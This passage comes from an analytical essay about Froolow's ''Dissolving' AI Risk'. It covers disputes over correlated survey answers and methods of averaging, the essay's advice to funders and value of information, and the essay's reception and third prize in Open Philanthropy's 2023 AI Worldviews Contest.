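To see how serious the problem was, Froolow calculated the correlations between the survey's answers. He found more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment question. More were positive than negative, which he accepted as some evidence that certain people are optimistic on all the questions. He still thought it reasonable to assume independence, because merging related steps had hardly changed the headline figure and nobody had made a strong theoretical case that particular steps were closely linked. The commenter found the correlations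 reassuringly small, and now saw the original objection more as an argument against complete independence than as an argument for the arithmetic mean.

The low answers look less reassuring. Ten respondents gave answers below 10%. Five gave one such answer, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If those 19 answers had fallen at random among the 42 respondents, each person would have had less than a 1% chance of having three or more. We would expect fewer than one such person in the survey, but there were three. Low answers tend to come from the same people, so most of them should be concentrated in the forecasts of a few optimists. Mixing spreads them over many more simulated worlds and lowers the risk in worlds that would otherwise have been dangerous.

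Another reader pointed out that the correlations should have used the logarithms of the probabilities, because the model multiplies them. A change from 1% to 10% affects the product as much as a change from 10% to 100%, but an ordinary correlation gives it much less weight. A better test is to compare the totals directly, as in the table. Froolow took that comparison to show that mixing might lower the result by about half, and didn't think this fatal when the uncertainty already covered a factor of ten or more. That estimate is fair. Mixing cuts the arithmetic mean by 44% and the geometric mean of odds by about 30%, while switching between the two averages changes the result by a factor of six to eight. But the effect of mixing still matters to the contest, because it moves the arithmetic mean from slightly above the Future Fund's 15% to well below it.

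*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed the essay among the prizewinners and credited it to Alex Bates, and the dispute resumed in the comments. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean, 9.7%. Ted Sanders, another entrant, objected that a single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. Sevilla replied that anybody who answers 0% isn't taking the question seriously, and that the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since one alarmed expert in ten can hold it at or above a tenth of that expert's estimate. He considered the assumption of independence the "core problem" and the choice of average not a major fault. He thought Froolow should have found each forecaster's total risk first and then combined the totals with the geometric mean of odds.

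This remedy can be applied to Froolow's data in two ways. One is to multiply each forecaster's six answers and take the geometric mean of odds of the products, which gives 2.3%, still below the contest's 3% threshold. The other is to take the geometric mean of odds of the same people's direct estimates of the overall risk, which gives 23.2%, ten times as high. This disagreement wasn't visible in the survey's summary table, because the 18.7% that Froolow compared with the 23.2% came from averaging each step before multiplying. The 2.3% is too low if people shied away from high probabilities or if a catastrophe can skip a step, as Carlsmith had warned. People may also overstate the risk when they don't have to break it down. Choosing between 2.3% and 23.2% therefore depends on how far we trust the six-step model, which can't be settled by any method of averaging.

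## The advice to funders and the essay's reception

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* ends with advice for funders, who have to decide how to spend their money before anyone settles how far to trust the six-step model. Because about half of the simulated worlds are low-risk and a few are very dangerous, Froolow recommends that funders have at least two plans instead of preparing for a middling risk. In a high-risk world, we might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to keep it from disempowering us. In a low-risk world, we might treat AI as we now treat natural pandemics, which Froolow says we handle mostly through an honour system, followed by a massive commitment of resources if an outbreak comes.

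The pandemic plan would suit only some of the low-risk worlds. A world can be low-risk because alignment is easy, even though nobody could contain a misaligned AI. In that world, a response that starts after a misaligned AI appears would come too late. Other worlds are low-risk only because of how the model treats misuse. If the simulation draws 2% for the step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, that world has at most a 2% risk of out-of-control AI catastrophe. But it also has a 98% chance of deliberate misuse if the earlier steps happen, and an honour system is a poor defence against that.

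### What it is worth to know

Froolow also wanted funders to spend far more on finding out which kind of world we live in. Economists call the gain from learning something before making a decision its value of information. In the comments, Froolow gave the example of someone who buys a house and is told that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The buyer then hears that an electrician called Smith did terrible work. Houses that Smith wired have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others have perhaps 1%. The buyer should first find out who wired the house, because if Smith did, they should sell it or replace the wiring, and if he didn't, they can do almost nothing and save money on insurance.

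For the risk to average 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. Suppose a fire would cost you $200,000, and new wiring costs $15,000 and lowers a Smith house's risk to the ordinary 1%. If you can't find out who wired your house, replacing the wiring is still worthwhile, because it lowers your expected loss over the next year by $18,000. If you can find out, there is an 82% chance that you won't need to replace it, so the information is worth about $12,200 to you. Froolow's figure for AI has the same basis, since knowing that we live in a low-risk world could save "potentially trillions of dollars" of unnecessary safety infrastructure.

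Information has no such value if you would do the same thing either way. A cheap smoke alarm is worth having in any of these houses. Froolow thinks the same is true of much current work on AI safety. The essay argues that most measures that were cost-effective before remain so, because the field is young and has many cheap opportunities left. Until funders have used those up, it makes little difference whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%. If so, learning which world we are in would also make little difference to those grants. The trillions matter only for decisions about whether to slow AI down or build very expensive defences, which governments mostly make. The Future Fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

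The claim about cost-effectiveness also needs qualification. A project that removes a fixed share of the risk does about a sixth as much good when the risk is 1.6% as when it is 9.65%. It is still a good use of money only if it was at least six times as cost-effective as it needed to be at the higher risk, and Froolow gave no figures for any project.

Froolow took the 1.6% risk seriously, and would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to save a stranger if the operation carried that chance of death. Froolow expected individuals to change their beliefs only a little, because most already accepted that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the result only moves them towards the lower end of that range. The essay leaves out other dangers, such as a country using AI to wage a genocidal war, and the dangers of too much caution, such as a pandemic that kills everyone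 because we delayed the AI that could have found a cure.

### Which step to study

Froolow also advised putting less effort into estimating the total risk and more into the individual steps. To find the most informative steps, he compared the answers drawn in "safe" worlds, with a risk below 3%, and "dangerous" worlds, with a risk above 35%. The answers about incentives to build AGI were much the same in both groups, so we would learn little from more research on incentives. The question about alignment was more useful, because many safe worlds but almost no dangerous ones had a probability of 20% or less that alignment is hard.

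The steps on misuse and containment were more informative still. Froolow set misuse aside because, in a world that counts as safe on account of misuse, an AI kills most of us anyway. For containment, a probability of failure below about 50% pointed to a safe world. This threshold is close to the survey's average answer of 57%, so researchers would have to estimate our chances of containing an AI quite precisely, with no past cases to learn from. The comparison also leaves out the simulated worlds with a risk between 3% and 35%, which are about two fifths of the total.

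*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* names containment in its summary as the step that gives the best early sign of which kind of world we live in, but names the ease of alignment in its conclusion. In the copy Open Philanthropy hosts, both passages name alignment, although the analysis between them favours containment. Froolow probably corrected the summary later but missed the conclusion.

Froolow also recommended containment as a theme for outreach, because non-experts differ most from experts on that step. This advice on persuasion assumes that the experts are right. Yet Froolow had explained the experts' greater worry as a selection effect, since people who find AI very worrying are the ones who take the time to become experts. A more neutral approach is to have the two sides examine their disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI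 risk* describes such a project, in which 22 generalist forecasters and specialists disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century.

### Dividing one risk into many worlds

The wiring example works because someone can look up who wired the house. The survey gives a spread of probabilities but no fact that separates the low ones from the high ones.

The FTX Foundation employee who had argued about averages with a pair of coins explained why this matters to a funder. Imagine that chance first selects one of two urns and then a ball from that urn, and that the overall probability of a dangerous ball is 10%. Many arrangements give this total:

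| Chance of getting the safer urn | Risk with the safer urn | Risk with the other urn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 19% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 99.1% |

The last arrangement looks the least promising if you can influence only the draw of the ball, because the choice of urn almost determines the result, but it is the most promising if you can influence which urn you get. Halving the chance of the bad urn then cuts the total risk from 10% to about 5%, whereas in the first arrangement even guaranteeing the safer urn only lowers the risk to 9.9%. So a division into worlds can guide a funder only if it is based on something the funder cannot change.

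The employee applied this to the survey's question about alignment. Suppose three quarters of experts are nearly certain that alignment is hard, and the rest are nearly certain that it isn't. If they disagree about a fixed fact, work on alignment may achieve little, since it is nearly hopeless if alignment is hard and unnecessary if it isn't. But their answers would also fit a three-quarters chance that anybody can build AGI, including groups with no alignment team, and a one-quarter chance that only well-funded developers can. A funder could then do a lot of good by helping to keep AGI in the hands of developers who have such teams. The survey doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. The employee concluded that a high chance of living in a low-risk world does not show that reducing the risk has little value.

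Another reader doubted that disagreement between respondents corresponds to differences between worlds. One respondent might be certain that our survival depends on an actual coin toss in 2040. A second might think alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both put the risk at 50%, but the first believes in one kind of world and the second in two, which research might tell apart. If everybody in the survey resembled the second respondent, the simulation would draw 50% every time and produce only one kind of world. The reader thought most people's views were like the second respondent's. If so, the simulation can miss large differences between possible worlds when people agree, and can create differences when people with the same evidence merely have different hunches.

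Froolow came closest to answering these objections elsewhere in the discussion. When the employee argued that funders should act on the average probability, Froolow replied that averaging loses information, and cited the essay's example of a clothes shop that learns people have 1.97 legs on average, orders lopsided trousers to match and sells none. The employee agreed that an average isn't enough for some decisions, such as whether to pay for information, but couldn't see how to build a similar example out of probabilities. The trousers are a poor comparison because no customer has 1.97 legs, whereas somebody who can't find out who wired a house is right to insure it as a 10% risk.

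Froolow made a bigger concession to a reader who said that funding decisions need a model of how far a given effort would lower the risk, for example from 21% to 16%. Froolow agreed that this would take "a totally different model" and said the essay was not about what to do about AI risk. That statement is hard to reconcile with the essay's list of recommendations for funders. The advice to study containment holds up best, because better evidence about whether we could stop a misaligned AI would be useful regardless of the survey or the simulated worlds.

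### From one contest to another

The Future Fund, the funder Froolow was writing for, never gave a verdict. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the businesses that had paid for the grants.

Eleven days later, Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the Future Fund's contest was probably over. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, would hold its own contest so that people's work on their entries wasn't wasted. It would have less prize money, different judges and different criteria. Work published after 23 September 2022 was eligible, so Froolow could enter the same essay.

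The new contest's criteria suited the essay better, because Froolow had always cared more about the spread of risks than about the average. The Future Fund's main prizes were for moving its estimates past set thresholds, and the FTX Foundation employee had not expected the essay to win one. In the new contest, an entry could also succeed by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, clarifying a concept or identifying a point that a disagreement depends on.

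The essay won one of two third prizes of $25,000 each, among 135 submissions. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and had liked some for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. A different panel might reasonably have chosen other winners. It is unclear from the announcement which of Froolow's arguments the judges found convincing. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

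In the comments, Chris Leong asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's mind. Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not moved views "a ton", even among the staff who had judged the contest. Schukraft was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, since the contest had asked for challenges to their view. So although the prize is good evidence that the judges thought the essay worth engaging with, it does little to show that they accepted its conclusion.

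A commenter called Zvi complained that the results were of little use to readers without knowing which points the judges had valued. Zvi set up prediction markets on whether each of the six winners would be worth the time to review. Zvi then reviewed one and did not expect to review four of the others, including Froolow's.

Ted Sanders was surprised that the essay had won. He accepted the method for the Fermi paradox, but splitting a probability into probabilities of probabilities and taking their geometric mean looked to him like "a sleight of hand" that lowered the number without adding information. After rereading the essay, he wrote that it made more sense, because the probabilities came from forecasters and Froolow had not divided them arbitrarily. In a second edit, he called the assumption of independence the greater error and regretted that the original discussion had focused so much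 on averages when there was more in the essay to debate.

Zach Stein-Perlman was harsher, calling the essay "methodologically doomed" and worrying that people would add the winning entries to reading lists out of respect for Open Philanthropy's judgement. He admitted that he had only shallowly engaged with the winners, and later in the thread that he hadn't read most of this essay.

There is little sign that the essay changed how anyone spends money. Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, listed it as an impact certificate, a tradable stake in the credit for a piece of work. The listing valued it at $1,000 and raised nothing. Other modellers have made more use of it, above all Martin, Chrisman and Englander in their interactive version of the Carlsmith model. In the sequel, Froolow turned to forecasters and asked them to set out the structure of their models, instead of implying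 that the real model is too complicated to explain in a single post.
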